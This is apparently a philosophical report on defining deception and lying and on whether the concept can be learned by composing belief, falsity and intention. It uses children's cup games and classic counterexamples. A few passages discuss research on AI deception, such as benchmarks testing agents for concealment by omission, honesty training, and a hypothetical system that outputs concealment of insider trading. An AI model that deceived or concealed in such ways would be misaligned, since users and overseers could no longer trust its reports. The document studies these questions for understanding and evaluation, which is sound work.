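# Whether deception can be defined from belief, falsity and intention, and learned by combining them

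## The question, and the terms it is put in

Philosophers commonly define deceiving as intentionally causing someone to believe something that one takes to be false. A learner might well understand belief, falsity, intention and causing before it understands deception. It could then perhaps acquire the concept of deception by combining these simpler concepts, and need only a few examples to do so. Acquiring a concept this way is called composition, and the simpler concepts are its components. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) describes an old theory that people acquire most of their concepts by composition. In its stock example, someone who has the concepts *unmarried* and *man* can combine them to form *bachelor*. It is unclear whether deception is like *bachelor*, because philosophers dispute its definition and its parts fit together in a more complicated way than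 *unmarried* and *man* do.

### One game, four answers

A child and an adult sit at a table with two cups, one red and one blue. The adult shuts his eyes while the child hides a sticker under one of the cups. He then asks her where it is, she answers, and he lifts one cup. If he finds the sticker, she loses it; otherwise she keeps it. Psychologists play this game with children, and *A Longitudinal Study of the Relations Between Theory of Mind, Executive Function* (Zhao, Shang and colleagues, 2021) used it to measure lying in three- and four-year-olds.

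In the simplest version, the child hides the sticker under the red cup and says "red". If her brother moves it to the blue cup while she is looking away and she still says "red", she has made an honest mistake. If the sticker is still under the red cup and she says "blue" so that the adult will look there, she has lied. Finally, suppose she has lied so often that the adult now looks under whichever cup she does not name. She has noticed this, so she truthfully says "red", and he lifts the blue cup. This is a double bluff, a truthful statement made to a distrustful hearer so that he will believe the opposite.

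| | Sticker is under | Child believes it is under | She says | She wants the adult to believe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful answer | red | red | red | red |
| Honest mistake | blue | red | red | red |
| Lie | red | red | blue | blue |
| Double bluff | red | red | red | blue |

The child wants the adult to believe something she believes is false in the lie and the double bluff, and something she believes is true in the truthful answer and the honest mistake. Whether her words are true doesn't distinguish the first two cases from the other two, since her words are true in the double bluff and false in the honest mistake.

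The double bluff has a well-known joke to itself, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) retells. Pavel says on a train that he is going to Pinsk. Trofim calls him a liar: Pavel only said Pinsk to make him think of Minsk, when he really is going to Pinsk. On the encyclopedia's account Pavel has not lied, because he believed what he said, even if he meant Trofim to end up with a false belief. The same entry notes that a lie remains a lie when nobody believes it. If the adult sees through the child's "blue" and lifts the red cup, she has lied to him, but on the definition above she has not deceived him, because she has caused no false belief. (Some psychologists count the failed attempt as deception too.)

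### Belief, falsity and intention

A belief is true if the world is the way the believer takes it to be, and false otherwise. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* contrasts this with desire, which is satisfied if the world comes to be the way the person wants. In the honest mistake, the child has a false belief about the sticker and passes it on. Statements can also be false, but a false statement is different from an untruthful one, which its speaker believes to be false, whether or not it is. If the brother has moved the sticker to the blue cup without the child's knowledge, and she says "blue" to mislead, her statement is untruthful even though it is true.

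Intention is harder to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) distinguishes an intention for the future, doing something intentionally, and the intention with which someone acts. It also reports the widely held view that intending involves a commitment that even a strong desire lacks. Deception depends mostly on the intention with which someone acts, which does not include everything the person expects to happen. The encyclopedia's example is a man paid to pump water into a house who keeps pumping after he learns that the water is poisoned. He does not intend the harm, yet most people would say that he poisons the household intentionally.

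The cups game has a milder case of the same kind. Suppose a child says "red" to the distrustful adult only because she has promised her mother to tell the truth, though she can see that he will lift the blue cup. She says the same thing as in the double bluff, with the same effect, but she foresees his false belief without acting in order to produce it. She therefore lacks the intention to deceive, which is the intention that someone come to hold, or keep, a belief one takes to be false. It is less clear whether she still deceives him *intentionally*, in the way that the man at the pump intentionally poisons the household.

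*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) sets out a definition of intention that Ward and colleagues drew up for artificial agents, and this definition separates the two children. An agent intends an outcome if that outcome is its reason for choosing one course of action over another. To test this, we suppose the outcome is guaranteed and ask whether the alternative would then have suited the agent just as well. Suppose the adult will believe "blue" whatever anyone tells him. The double-bluffing child would now be as happy to say "blue" as "red", so the false belief was her reason for saying "red". The child with the promise would still say "red", so that child had a different reason.

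Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to oneself and others. *Non-linearities in Theory-of-Mind Development* adds the ability to use them to predict and explain what people do. The classic test of theory of mind, by the psychologists Wimmer and Perner, resembles the honest mistake. As *Pragmatics in the False-Belief Task* tells the story, a boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in a green cupboard and goes out to play, and his mother moves it while he is gone. The child who hears the story knows where the chocolate is now, but has to say what Maxi believes.

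A first-order belief is a belief about the world, such as the adult's belief that the sticker is under the blue cup. A second-order belief is a belief about someone's belief. To plan the lie, the child needs to think only about the adult's first-order belief, because he will believe her when she says "blue". To plan the double bluff, she has to foresee his second-order belief. He hears "red", concludes that she believes the sticker is *not* under the red cup, and lifts the blue one. *Children's second-order lying* (Fu, Ding and colleagues, 2018) uses "second-order lying" for the mixture of lies and truths with which children outwit an opponent who expects deceit. The truths in that mixture are double bluffs, which this report does not count as lies.

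### Having the concept, being able to deceive, and being disposed not to

In this report, someone has the concept of deception if they can classify cases correctly, including new ones. They count lies and double bluffs as deception, but not truthful answers or honest mistakes. Researchers disagree about what a concept is. Most cognitive scientists take concepts to be mental representations, while some philosophers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, hold that having the concept *cat* may just be the ability to tell cats from non-cats and draw certain inferences about them. Correct classification is good evidence of having the concept on the first view and a large part of having it on the second, so we don't need to settle this dispute to study how the concept is learned.

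Children seem to be able to deceive before they understand what deception is. Most begin to tell lies at two or three, according to Vendetti, Kamawar and Andrews (2019), in *Theory of Mind and Preschoolers’ Understanding of Misdeed and Politeness Lies*. Yet in the older studies they review, children up to the age of eight called honest mistakes lies. In later experiments with simpler stories, preschoolers did much better, though three- to five-year-olds still did worse than chance when telling a lie from a mistake required tracking what a character knew. A three-year-old who wins at the cups game may have noticed only that naming the empty cup gets her the sticker. Conversely, a person who understands deception perfectly may be bad at lying. Zhao and colleagues explain that a liar has to hold back the truth, which comes to mind first, while keeping it in memory and making up an alternative.

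Someone can also understand the concept of deception without being disposed to avoid deceiving. Courts that examine child witnesses have assumed that a child who understands lying is less likely to lie. *Children's conceptual knowledge of lying and its relation to their actual behaviors* (2002) tested this assumption in three experiments with about 400 children between three and seven. Most of them understood what lying is and that people should tell the truth, but many of those children then lied to hide something they had done. Getting them to promise to tell the truth reduced the lying.

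A machine's output alone cannot show that the machine aims to mislead. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, imagines a system that flips two coins. One determines whether it says it will trade on inside information, and the other whether it says it will admit this to the user. A quarter of the time it says it will trade and hide this from the user, but nothing in the system selects the concealment for its effect on anyone's beliefs.

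A language model can deceive in the full traditional sense only if it has beliefs and intentions. Whether it has them is highly controversial, as Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) say in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) takes the pragmatic view that a system has a belief to the extent that one can predict its behaviour by treating it as an agent with that belief. Having the *concept* of deception requires less than deceiving does, since a system with no intentions of its own might still correctly identify which stories about children and cups involve deception.

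This matters for AI because developers hope to use feedback to train models not to deceive. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), for instance, rules out creating false impressions even with technically true statements. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) found that rewarding a model for traits such as honesty improved its results on deception tests not used in training. Such training can work as intended only if the category the model learns from the feedback is deception, rather than a similar one such as saying false things.

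### The argument for learning by composition

The argument that a learner could acquire the concept of deception by combining the concepts of belief, falsity and intention needs four premises. The wording and the division into premises are this report's reconstruction and don't come from any single author.

1. Some rule picks out deception in terms of the components: belief, falsity, intention and causing.
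2. The learner has these components.
3. The learner can combine them in the structure that the rule requires.
4. The learner's evidence favours that combination over rival rules, which fit the same examples but class new cases differently.

The rule in premise 1 would most naturally be a definition, a set of conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient. Laurence and Margolis (1999), in *Concepts and Cognitive Science*, illustrate the idea with *bachelor* again, as *not married*, *male* and *adult*. Attempts to define more interesting concepts this way have gone badly. Edmund Gettier challenged the traditional definition of knowledge as justified true belief in 1963, and philosophers have not agreed on a replacement since. The next three sections, on deceiving, on lying and on deception without intention, test premise 1 by looking for counterexamples, cases that a definition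 wrongly includes or excludes. But the premise requires only that a rule exist, and a learner might pick up a rule that nobody has written down. The section on the lack of an agreed definition considers this possibility, and also the possibility that people use no strict rule and instead class cases by their likeness to a typical deception.

Premise 2 can hold in part, because a child may have some components of theory of mind and lack others. The scale that Zhao and colleagues used has five components: understanding that people can want different things, that they can believe different things, that one person can know what another does not, that a belief can be false, and that people's feelings follow from their beliefs, even mistaken ones. The sections on the evidence from children and from language models cover which components these learners have and whether they use them together, which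 also bears on premise 3.

The honest mistake contains all the components of deception but is not deception. The child intends the adult to believe that the sticker is under the red cup, she causes him to believe it, and the belief is false. A careless reader could therefore apply the short formula that Williams and colleagues give for the standard view, "intentionally causing another agent to form a false belief", to her case. But she does not intend him to believe something that she thinks is false, as deception requires. Premise 3 says that the learner can combine the components correctly, and the section on how the components combine works out what the correct combination is.

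Premise 4 is about evidence, and the section on how many examples a learner would need tests it, as does some of the work on language models. If a learner sees only plain lies and plain truthful answers, each correctly labelled, three rules fit every example: "she wants him to believe what she thinks false", "she says something false" and "she says something she believes to be false". More plain lies would not rule out any of them. A correctly labelled honest mistake would rule out the second, but ruling out the third takes an example like the double bluff.

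## What counts as deceiving: the traditional definition and its counterexamples

The Oxford English Dictionary defines "deceive" as "to cause to believe what is false". Most philosophers who quote this definition reject it as too broad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on lying and deception, by James Edwin Mahon, gives several reasons. A white object that looks red in a certain light causes people to believe something false, so by the dictionary's definition a mere appearance can deceive. So can a speaker who has no idea that her listener has misunderstood her. For example, Steffi tells Paul that there is a talk on Friday about "Lewis and the Christians". She means the philosopher David Lewis, but Paul thinks she means C. S. Lewis. In another example, Steffi wrongly believes that there is no philosophy talk on Friday and tells Paul so, and he believes her. The dictionary's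 definition counts this as deception too, although Steffi has made an honest mistake, like the one in the cups game.

A few philosophers accept that result. Alfred Mele once told his son that the son's keys were on Mele's desk. He believed this, but it was false, and he argues that he unintentionally deceived his son. People say "unless I am deceived" when they mean "unless I am mistaken", and Mele takes the active verb to have a matching sense, the dictionary one of causing a false belief. Krstić (2023), in *A Functional Analysis of Human Deception*, replies that the argument depends on a hidden and false premise, that deceiving and causing a false belief are the same thing. The reply seems right about the idiom at least. Someone who says "unless I am deceived, I left my keys in the car" is admitting that he may be wrong, without suggesting that anyone or anything deceived him. Many philosophers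 therefore use "mislead" for causing a false belief, intentionally or not, and keep "deceive" for doing it intentionally.

### The traditional definition

The usual correction gives the traditional five-part definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy labels D1: to deceive is to intentionally cause someone to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false.

- The victim has a certain belief.
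- That belief is false.
- The deceiver caused the victim to have it.
- The deceiver knows or believes that it is false.
- The deceiver caused it intentionally.

The definition requires the victim's belief to be false and the deceiver to believe that it is false. The second condition can hold without the first. Suppose again that the child's brother has secretly moved the sticker to the blue cup, and she says "blue" to mislead the adult. The adult believes her, lifts the blue cup and finds the sticker. She thought she was giving him a false belief, but it was true, so she has not deceived him about where the sticker is.

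D1 does not require the deceiver to say anything. In Immanuel Kant's example, to catch a thief, a man packs a bag as though he were going on holiday. A person can also deceive by wearing a wedding ring when she is not married, or by keeping quiet. If the deceiver does speak, her words can be true, as in a double bluff, and she need not be speaking to her victim. Two criminals who know that the FBI is tapping their telephone can deceive the agents by mentioning a false time for a pick-up. This case counts against the definition in *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions* (Heidenreich 2016), a review of attempts to write such definitions in logic, which includes an addressee among the conditions for deceiving. The victim need not be a person, since D1 applies to anything that can have beliefs, which may include chimpanzees, dogs and infants.

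The philosopher Gilbert Ryle used the term "achievement verbs" for verbs that apply only if something is achieved. "Deceive" is one of them, but "lie" is not, since a lie that nobody believes is still a lie. This difference affects what a learner can get from an example. A learner can tell whether the child in the cups game has lied from what she believed, what she said and what she wanted the adult to think. To tell whether she has deceived him, the learner also needs to know what he ended up believing. A story that stops at her answer can show that she lied and tried to deceive him, but not that she succeeded.

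### Deceivers with no opinion

In an example from Bas van Fraassen, Michael has no idea whether a bridge is safe, but he convinces Gertrude that it is. The bridge is in fact dangerous. Van Fraassen thinks Michael has deceived her, but under D1 he has not, because he does not believe that the bridge is dangerous. Annette Barnes gives a case in which the deceiver makes no claim. A reclusive rabbit lives in Evelyn's garden, and Alyce puts a fake one there to guarantee that Evelyn will believe she is seeing a rabbit, whichever one she sees. Evelyn sees the fake and telephones Alyce to say that she is looking at a rabbit. Alyce cannot know which one Evelyn has seen, so she does not believe that Evelyn is wrong, but she still seems to have deceived her.

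Both cases count against the requirement that the deceiver believe the victim's belief to be false. D2, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Thomas Carson, weakens this requirement by requiring only that the belief be false and that the deceiver not believe it is true. D2 therefore covers people who talk confidently about things they know nothing about, a practice philosophers since Harry Frankfurt have called bullshit. Heidenreich's example is an estate agent who praises the satisfaction of previous tenants he did not know. In the cups game, a child who has forgotten where she put the sticker might say "red" in a firm voice. If she is wrong and the adult believes her, she has deceived him on D2 but not on D1.

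English law applies the same test as D2. Littleton Chambers (2025), a group of barristers, describe deceiving someone as making a false representation "without belief in its truth", which the claimant is meant to believe and does. But a court has to decide who should pay for a loss, and Gertrude's loss is the same whether Michael thought the bridge dangerous or had no view. The legal test is therefore weak evidence of what "deceive" ordinarily means.

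*A Definition of Deceiving* (Mahon 2007) defends, against Barnes, the stricter requirement that the deceiver must know or truly believe that the victim's belief is false. One way to defend it is to redescribe the bridge case. When Michael tells Gertrude that the bridge is safe, he implies that he has some reason to think so, and he knows that he has none. He has therefore caused her to have a false belief about him, rather than about the bridge, and he knows it is false, so D1 already covers the case. This works less well for the rabbit, because Alyce never suggested to Evelyn that she knew anything about it. A defender of D1 would have to say that Alyce set up something likely to deceive and got the result she wanted, but did not strictly deceive. This answer is a little awkward, though the case itself is perhaps at least as awkward.

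### Keeping a false belief alive

The most common objection to D1 is about the word "cause". D1 describes someone who gives the victim a new belief, but a deceiver may only need to protect an old one. Suppose the adult already thinks the sticker is under the blue cup, starts to have doubts, and moves his hand towards the red one. The child glances hopefully at the blue cup and he goes back to it. She has stopped him from giving up a false belief without giving him a new one. D3 therefore extends D1: the deceiver intentionally causes the victim to believe something false, *or to persist in believing it*.

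It can be hard to tell when someone has caused a belief to persist. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan's 1977 article, the starting point for most later work, requires that the victim would have lost or given up the belief "but for the act" of the deceiver. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts a weaker condition, that the victim would have been more likely to lose the belief without the act. If the adult would probably have returned to the blue cup without the child's glance, the glance may meet the weaker condition but not the stricter one.

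Philosophers who agree on little else accept this repair. Mahon's own definition includes it. Cohen (2018), in *Manipulation and Deception*, quotes a version of Carson's that makes it together with the change for deceivers who have no opinion. Computer scientists have adopted it too: Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, a survey of how researchers test language models for deception, define deception as producing outputs that "systematically induce or maintain false beliefs". (That definition also leaves out intention, which is far more controversial.)

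### Surgery, drugs and evidence

Andrew wants Ben to believe that there are vampires in England, so he makes him believe it by operating on his brain, drugging him or giving him an electric shock. Andrew has intentionally caused a belief that he knows to be false, which satisfies D1, D2 and D3. Yet it sounds wrong to say that he has *deceived* Ben, because the ordinary word seems to cover only some ways of causing a false belief, while the definitions so far allow any.

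Mahon's remedy is D4, a modified version of a definition by Gary Fuller. It requires the deceiver to bring about evidence, and the victim to acquire or keep the false belief on the basis of that evidence. Mahon arrives at D4 after rejecting six earlier definitions, including the dictionary's and Fuller's original. He says deceiving must involve the agency of the person deceived. Ben's agency plays no part in the operation, but it does if Andrew instead writes a book arguing that England has vampires, which convinces Ben when he reads it.

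The words "on the basis of" also matter. Heidenreich imagines an estate agent who dresses like an expert but isn't one. The customer believes he is an expert, but only because a friend said so. The agent has not deceived the customer, because the misleading evidence of his clothes did not produce the false belief.

D4 has a consequence that many people would hesitate to accept. Suppose Andrew does not write the book but gets Ben to read somebody else's, knowing that it is wrong and intending it to give Ben a false belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that under D4 Andrew does not deceive Ben, because he did not bring about the evidence. But "bringing about evidence" could also mean bringing it to Ben's notice, and on that reading D4 would count Andrew as a deceiver.

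Cohen agrees that surgery is not deception, but thinks that merely requiring the victim to use his own judgment leaves the definition too broad. A drug company makes its tranquillisers blue because people associate blue with calm, and buyers falsely believe that they are more potent than a rival's otherwise identical orange pills. A house-seller makes the rooms smell of fresh pine, having read that this works, and buyers overestimate what the house is worth. In both cases the buyers use their own judgment and the seller wants them to form a false belief, but in Cohen's view neither seller deceives anyone. Pills have to be some colour, and a colour is neither true nor false. Kant's packed bag is different, because by common understanding it conveys that its owner is about to travel, and that is false.

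These verdicts rest on a distinction between impairing someone's judgment, as manipulation of the kind in Cohen's examples does, and giving them false information while their judgment works normally, as deception does. Cohen therefore prefers to describe deception as intentionally convincing someone of a falsehood. The deceiver has to communicate something false, and this has to directly cause the false belief. He counts a literally true remark as communicating a falsehood if competent hearers would normally take it to imply one.

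*Deceiving versus manipulating* replies directly to Cohen. It accepts that people can manipulate others into false beliefs without deceiving them, and adds that this is even more common than he suggests, especially online. But it rejects his definition for excluding clear cases of deception, and defends one based on evidence. Barnes's rabbit example suggests why such a definition might be better. A fake rabbit on a lawn is misleading evidence of a rabbit, but it is hard to say what message Alyce sent by putting it there. The evidence definition also handles the pine scent well, since the scent is no evidence of what a house will sell for, even if it affects the buyer's mood. The blue pills are harder to classify, because a buyer who infers from the colour that the pill is strong is treating the colour as evidence, even if it is bad evidence.

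One could also keep D1 unchanged and say that Andrew the surgeon deceives Ben by unusual means. Cohen grants that it would not be illogical to count every intentional creation of a false belief as deception. His argument, like the argument for D4, rests on how people use the word. It is therefore fairly strong in the surgery case, where hardly anyone would say "deceived", but much weaker in the case of the pills.

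### Taking the truth away

In every case so far the victim has ended up with a false belief, but Chisholm and Feehan thought that deception didn't require this. Someone might hide a section of the newspaper so that another reader won't learn about an earthquake in a distant country. Or he might distract a person who permanently forgets things when distracted, so that she loses a true memory. Chisholm and Feehan call cases like these *negative* deception. In *positive* deception the victim gains or keeps a false belief. D5 covers both kinds by defining deceiving as intentionally causing another person to acquire or keep a false belief, or to lose or fail to acquire a true one.

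Fehige and Wessels (2019), in *Deception and the Desires That Speak against It*, list similar effects and add changes of degree, since a false belief can grow stronger and a true one weaker. If the adult is fairly sure, correctly, that the sticker is under the red cup, and the child's "hmm, maybe blue" makes him less sure, his true belief has weakened, though he doesn't yet believe anything false.

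The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects to D5 on the grounds that being ignorant differs from being mistaken. Not knowing the capital of Estonia, for example, is different from believing that it is Riga. In the film *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, a company erases people's memories of past relationships at their request. This makes them ignorant but does not deceive them. Chisholm and Feehan concede that Augustine and Aquinas did not count hiding the truth as deception either.

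The cups game supports this reply. By hiding the sticker under a cup, the child intentionally keeps the adult from acquiring a true belief about where it is. Under D5, she has therefore deceived him before he asks her anything, even if she then tells him the truth. D5 also implies that every game of hide-and-seek begins with a deception.

Hiding the newspaper section can seem like deceiving, probably because it tends to leave the reader with a false belief. If she thinks she has read the whole paper, she may conclude that nothing much happened abroad. If the person who hid the section intended her to think so, he already deceives her under D1. If she draws no such conclusion, it is more natural to say that he kept her in the dark.

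D5 also conflicts with D4. It doesn't require evidence, so it again counts the surgeon who gives Ben his belief in vampires as a deceiver. One could restore the requirement for false beliefs, but it would not fit the loss of true ones, because a person who forgets something through distraction, or through the memory-erasing device in *Men in Black*, does not lose the belief on the basis of evidence. Anyone who denies that the surgeon is a deceiver, on the grounds that he bypasses Ben's judgment, should also deny that the user of that device is a deceiver.

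### Saying nothing

D1 to D5 all require the deceiver to cause something. Chisholm and Feehan hold that a person can also deceive by *allowing* something to happen, which they call deception by omission, as opposed to deception by commission. For example, an employee who knows that the company forced out its chief executive for mismanaging funds lets someone go on reading a false news story that he resigned for health reasons, or a parent does not correct a child's belief in Santa Claus. The deceiver can cause or allow each of four effects on the victim, so their classification has eight kinds of deception. Here they are with examples from the cups game, in which the sticker is under the red cup.

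| What happens to the adult | The child causes it (commission) | The child allows it (omission) |
|---|---|---|
| He gains a false belief (positive) | She says "blue" and he believes her | Her brother says "blue" and she does not correct him |
| He keeps a false belief (positive) | He begins to doubt that it is under blue, and she glances at the blue cup | He thinks it is under blue, and she leaves him to think so |
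| He loses a true belief (negative) | He has peeked, and she distracts him until he forgets | He has peeked, and she lets a noise outside distract him until he forgets |
| He fails to gain a true belief (negative) | He is about to peek, and she covers the cups | He has no idea where it is, and she does not tell him |

D1 covers only the top left-hand cell. D3 and D4 also cover the cell below it, and D5 covers the whole left-hand column. D6 adds "or intentionally allow" to D5 and so covers the whole table. Chisholm and Feehan's own definition, D7, covers the same eight kinds but drops the word "intentionally", so a person can also deceive by accident.

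The objection that ignorance is not error applies to the two lower rows in either column. The two positive kinds of omission remain, and the problem with them is how common they are. People constantly hear claims they know to be false and, for all sorts of reasons, don't correct them. A passenger who overhears a stranger on a train say that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and decides not to interrupt, has intentionally allowed a false belief to continue, but it would be very odd to say that she has deceived him. The employee who says nothing about the chief executive is a more plausible deceiver if he is talking to someone about to invest in the company. The difference seems to be whether the other person could expect to be told.

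Researchers who test AI systems for deception have run into the same difficulty. *AgentDecept* (2026), a test of AI agents that use software tools, counts an omission as concealment only if the agent knew the fact, the fact was material, and leaving it out would, in that context, give the user a false understanding. All 50 benchmarks that Shi and colleagues surveyed test whether models make things up, but only 18% test for omission. They explain that this is partly because testing for omission requires specifying what the model *should* have said.

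Some silences communicate something, and D6 is not needed to cover them. Fallis, in *Lying and omissions*, discusses them using two of the philosopher Paul Grice's rules of conversation: do not say what you believe to be false, and say as much as the conversation requires. A listener who assumes that a speaker is following the second rule will draw conclusions from what the speaker leaves out. One of Heidenreich's examples is an estate agent who does not mention that the last tenant moved out because of noisy neighbours. A customer who has asked about the flat will take the agent's silence to mean that there is nothing wrong with the neighbours. The agent has then *caused* a false belief and supplied the evidence for it, so D4 covers the case. The same goes for the child whose brother says "blue", if the adult looks at her to see whether she objects. The adult can infer nothing from her silence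 only if he does not know that she is listening. In that case she merely allows his mistake, and it is doubtful whether she deceives him.

### Which repairs need a new component

The argument for learning by composition requires a rule that identifies deception in terms of belief, falsity, intention and causing. A learner with these four components could build the rules in three of the repairs. D2 moves a "not", and D3 covers keeping a belief as well as gaining one. D5 adds true beliefs and their loss, which a learner can represent with belief, falsity, causing and negation. The disputes about these rules make it harder to say which one is right, and so which examples a learner would need, but they are no reason to think that a learner needs more components.

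D4 needs the concept of evidence, and D6 and D7 need the concept of allowing. Neither concept is on the list. Allowing may be the easier one to add. To allow something is, roughly, to be able to prevent it and not do so, and to prevent something is to cause it not to happen. So a learner who understands causing, and what people are able to do, may already have most of what they need to understand allowing. *The Many Faces of Deception* (Sakama and Caminada 2010) defines both deception by commission and deception by omission in a formal logic of action and belief.

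The idea of evidence is harder to build from the original four components, since one can know that Andrew caused Ben's belief without knowing whether he used a scalpel or a book. But a learner with a reasonable theory of mind may already have the idea. A child who understands that the adult doesn't know where the sticker is *because* his eyes were shut has begun to connect what people believe with what they have had a chance to see. If D4 is right, the premise is false with four components but may be true with five, and the argument would then also have to assume that the learner has the fifth. Cohen's account requires more, because a learner would have to know what competent hearers normally take a remark or a gesture to mean.

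The condition that separates the employee talking to an investor from the passenger on the train threatens the premise most. It depends on what people are entitled to expect others to tell them, which no combination of belief, falsity, intention and causing seems to capture. D1 to D5 avoid this condition by denying that anyone deceives by merely allowing a false belief. Fehige and Wessels expect that any adequate account of deception is "bound to be complicated", and they may be right, but some complications matter more to a learner than others. A learner that had acquired only D1 would misclassify the surgeon but would probably never meet such a case, whereas it would very often meet people who keep quiet.

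## What counts as lying, and whether a lie must aim to deceive

Keeping quiet may deceive someone, but it is not lying, because a lie has to be a statement. The traditional definition of lying, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives it, has four conditions: a person makes a statement, believes it to be false, addresses it to another person, and intends that other person to believe it to be true.

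- Statement: the speaker states something.
- Untruthfulness: she believes that what she states is false.
- Addressee: she states it to another person.
- Intention to deceive: she intends that person to believe it.

This definition uses belief, falsity and intention, but not causing, because a lie need not succeed. A learner who had the components would therefore need only one more concept, stating something. But many philosophers now reject the fourth condition, and some of their replacements for it are much harder to build from the components.

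### The four conditions

Making a statement means using conventional signs, such as words, sign language or Morse code. A nod in answer to a question can therefore be a lie, but a wig or a false limp cannot, even if it deceives. Silence is a statement only where a convention gives it a meaning. In *People v. Meza*, a 1987 California case, a prospective juror did not raise his hand in response to questions. State law treated conduct as a statement if the person intended it as a substitute for words, so his silence amounted to answering "no", and he was guilty of perjury.

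The untruthfulness condition assumes that speakers either believe what they say or believe the opposite, but people are often unsure. Marsili, in *Lying and Insincerity*, considers a political leader who announces that Iraq has weapons of mass destruction when he thinks this is only probably false, or has no idea whether it is true. If lying requires only that a speaker not believe what he says, the leader who has no idea is lying too. Marsili prefers to call a speaker insincere if he is more confident that his statement is false than that it is true. Lies then change gradually into other statements as the speaker becomes less confident that they are false. This complicates the definition, but a learner who understands belief could presumably learn what it is to be more or less sure.

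Under the addressee condition, the two criminals who mention a false pick-up time on a tapped telephone do not lie to the FBI agents, though they may deceive them. Some philosophers find the condition too strict. A homeowner who wakes in the night and shouts "I'm bringing my rifle down there", when he has no rifle, seems to be lying to any burglars downstairs, even if he doesn't know whether there are any.

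The intention to deceive has to concern the statement itself. A servant who tells an unwelcome visitor that "Madam is not at home" isn't lying if they both understand this to mean that she doesn't want to see him. A husband who tells his wife that an ugly dress looks good on her is lying, because he wants her to believe it. A harder case is a crime boss who suspects that a henchman is a police informant and tells him that there are no informants in the organisation. The boss doesn't expect the henchman to believe this, but wants him to think that the boss does. The traditional definition implies that the boss isn't lying, which is hard to accept, so several philosophers allow the speaker to intend either that the hearer believe the statement or that he believe the speaker believes it. *Lying and Deception* (Fallis, 2010) also argues that the traditional definition fails even for lies that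 do aim to deceive, and proposes two others.

### Lying without deceiving, and deceiving without lying

In Jean-Paul Sartre's story "The Wall", Pablo Ibbieta is a prisoner awaiting execution in the Spanish Civil War. His guards ask him where his comrade Ramon Gris is. Ibbieta thinks Gris is with his cousins, but he tells them that Gris is hiding in the cemetery. By chance Gris is there, and the guards arrest him. Ibbieta's statement was true, although he believed it was false. He lied, but he did not deceive the guards about where Gris was. He did leave them with a false belief about himself, since they thought he had told them what he knew. A liar usually deceives a trusting hearer at least in this way, but may deceive no one if nobody believes him.

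People can also deceive without lying. A palter is a truthful statement made in order to suggest something false. For example, John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers that Valentino has been ill with mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she had a date with him the night before. Pavel's double bluff about Pinsk also uses a truth to deceive, but it works only if Trofim distrusts him, whereas Mary's answer would deceive John if he trusted her and drew the natural conclusion that she hadn't seen Valentino.

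| | Speaker believes the statement | Statement is true | Speaker aims to deceive | Lie, on the traditional definition | Hearer deceived on the matter in question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child says "blue" and the adult believes her | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Child says "blue" and the adult sees through it | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Ibbieta on Gris | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Mary on Valentino | yes | yes | yes | no | yes, if John draws the conclusion |
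| Pavel on Pinsk | yes | yes | yes | no | yes, if Trofim distrusts him |

Lying and deceiving therefore overlap, but neither contains the other. On the traditional definition, every liar at least tries to deceive. If the critics of the fourth condition are right, some people lie without intending to deceive anyone.

### Hints, metaphors and pictures

The boundary between lying and paltering is less firm than the table suggests. A dying woman asks her doctor whether her son is well. The doctor saw him yesterday, when he was fine, but knows that he died soon afterwards. If the doctor says "He's fine", she lies. If she says "I saw him yesterday and he was fine", most theorists would say that she misleads the woman without lying. Viebahn, in *What does it take to tell a lie?*, describes a test of whether the speaker could consistently deny having lied. After the second answer, the doctor could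 protest that she never claimed the son was well today, but she could not consistently say this after answering "He's fine".

By this test, people can lie without literally saying the false thing they want to get across. A gardener whose tomato crop has failed tells a friend, "I've got tomatoes coming out of my ears." She can hardly defend herself by appealing to the literal meaning of her words. People can also lie without words. Martha alters a photograph to show Oscar and Paula kissing, which they never did, and sends it to Nora without comment. In an experiment that Viebahn ran with Alex Wiegmann, participants rated pictures like Martha's as lies, and their ratings did not differ significantly from those for spoken lies.

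Viebahn therefore thinks commitment matters most. A liar communicates something she believes to be false and commits herself to it, whether by words, metaphor or picture, while someone who only misleads avoids the commitment. The results of *Lying, Deceptive Implicatures, and Commitment* (Wiegmann, Willemsen and Meibauer, 2021) fit this view. Wiegmann and colleagues gave 400 people fourteen stories in which a speaker implied something she believed to be false. Participants on the whole classed the implied claim as a lie in ten of the stories, and their ratings closely followed how committed they thought the speaker was to it.

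By contrast, participants in an earlier study by Weissman and Terkourafi rated only two of fifteen such remarks as lies. Viebahn attributes much of the difference to the wording of the stories. When Wiegmann repeated the study and added that the speaker *wanted* the hearer to believe the false thing, ratings rose for every story, and nine of the fifteen remarks were clearly rated as lies. Still, people tend to rate such remarks well below plain lies. A learner who picked up the word "lie" from ordinary speakers would therefore get inconsistent labels for palters, and would hear them called lies more often than most philosophers allow.

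### Can a lie be true?

Philosophers also disagree about Ibbieta. Thomas Carson thinks that a lie has to be false, and supports this with a story about fishing. Two friends each catch a fish, but their lines have crossed, so the man with the big fish thinks he has caught the small one. They throw both fish back. The man later tells his father, meaning to deceive him, that he caught a very large fish. Carson thinks the man has only tried to lie. Most theorists side with Augustine, who held that a person can lie while telling the truth if he believes that what he says is false.

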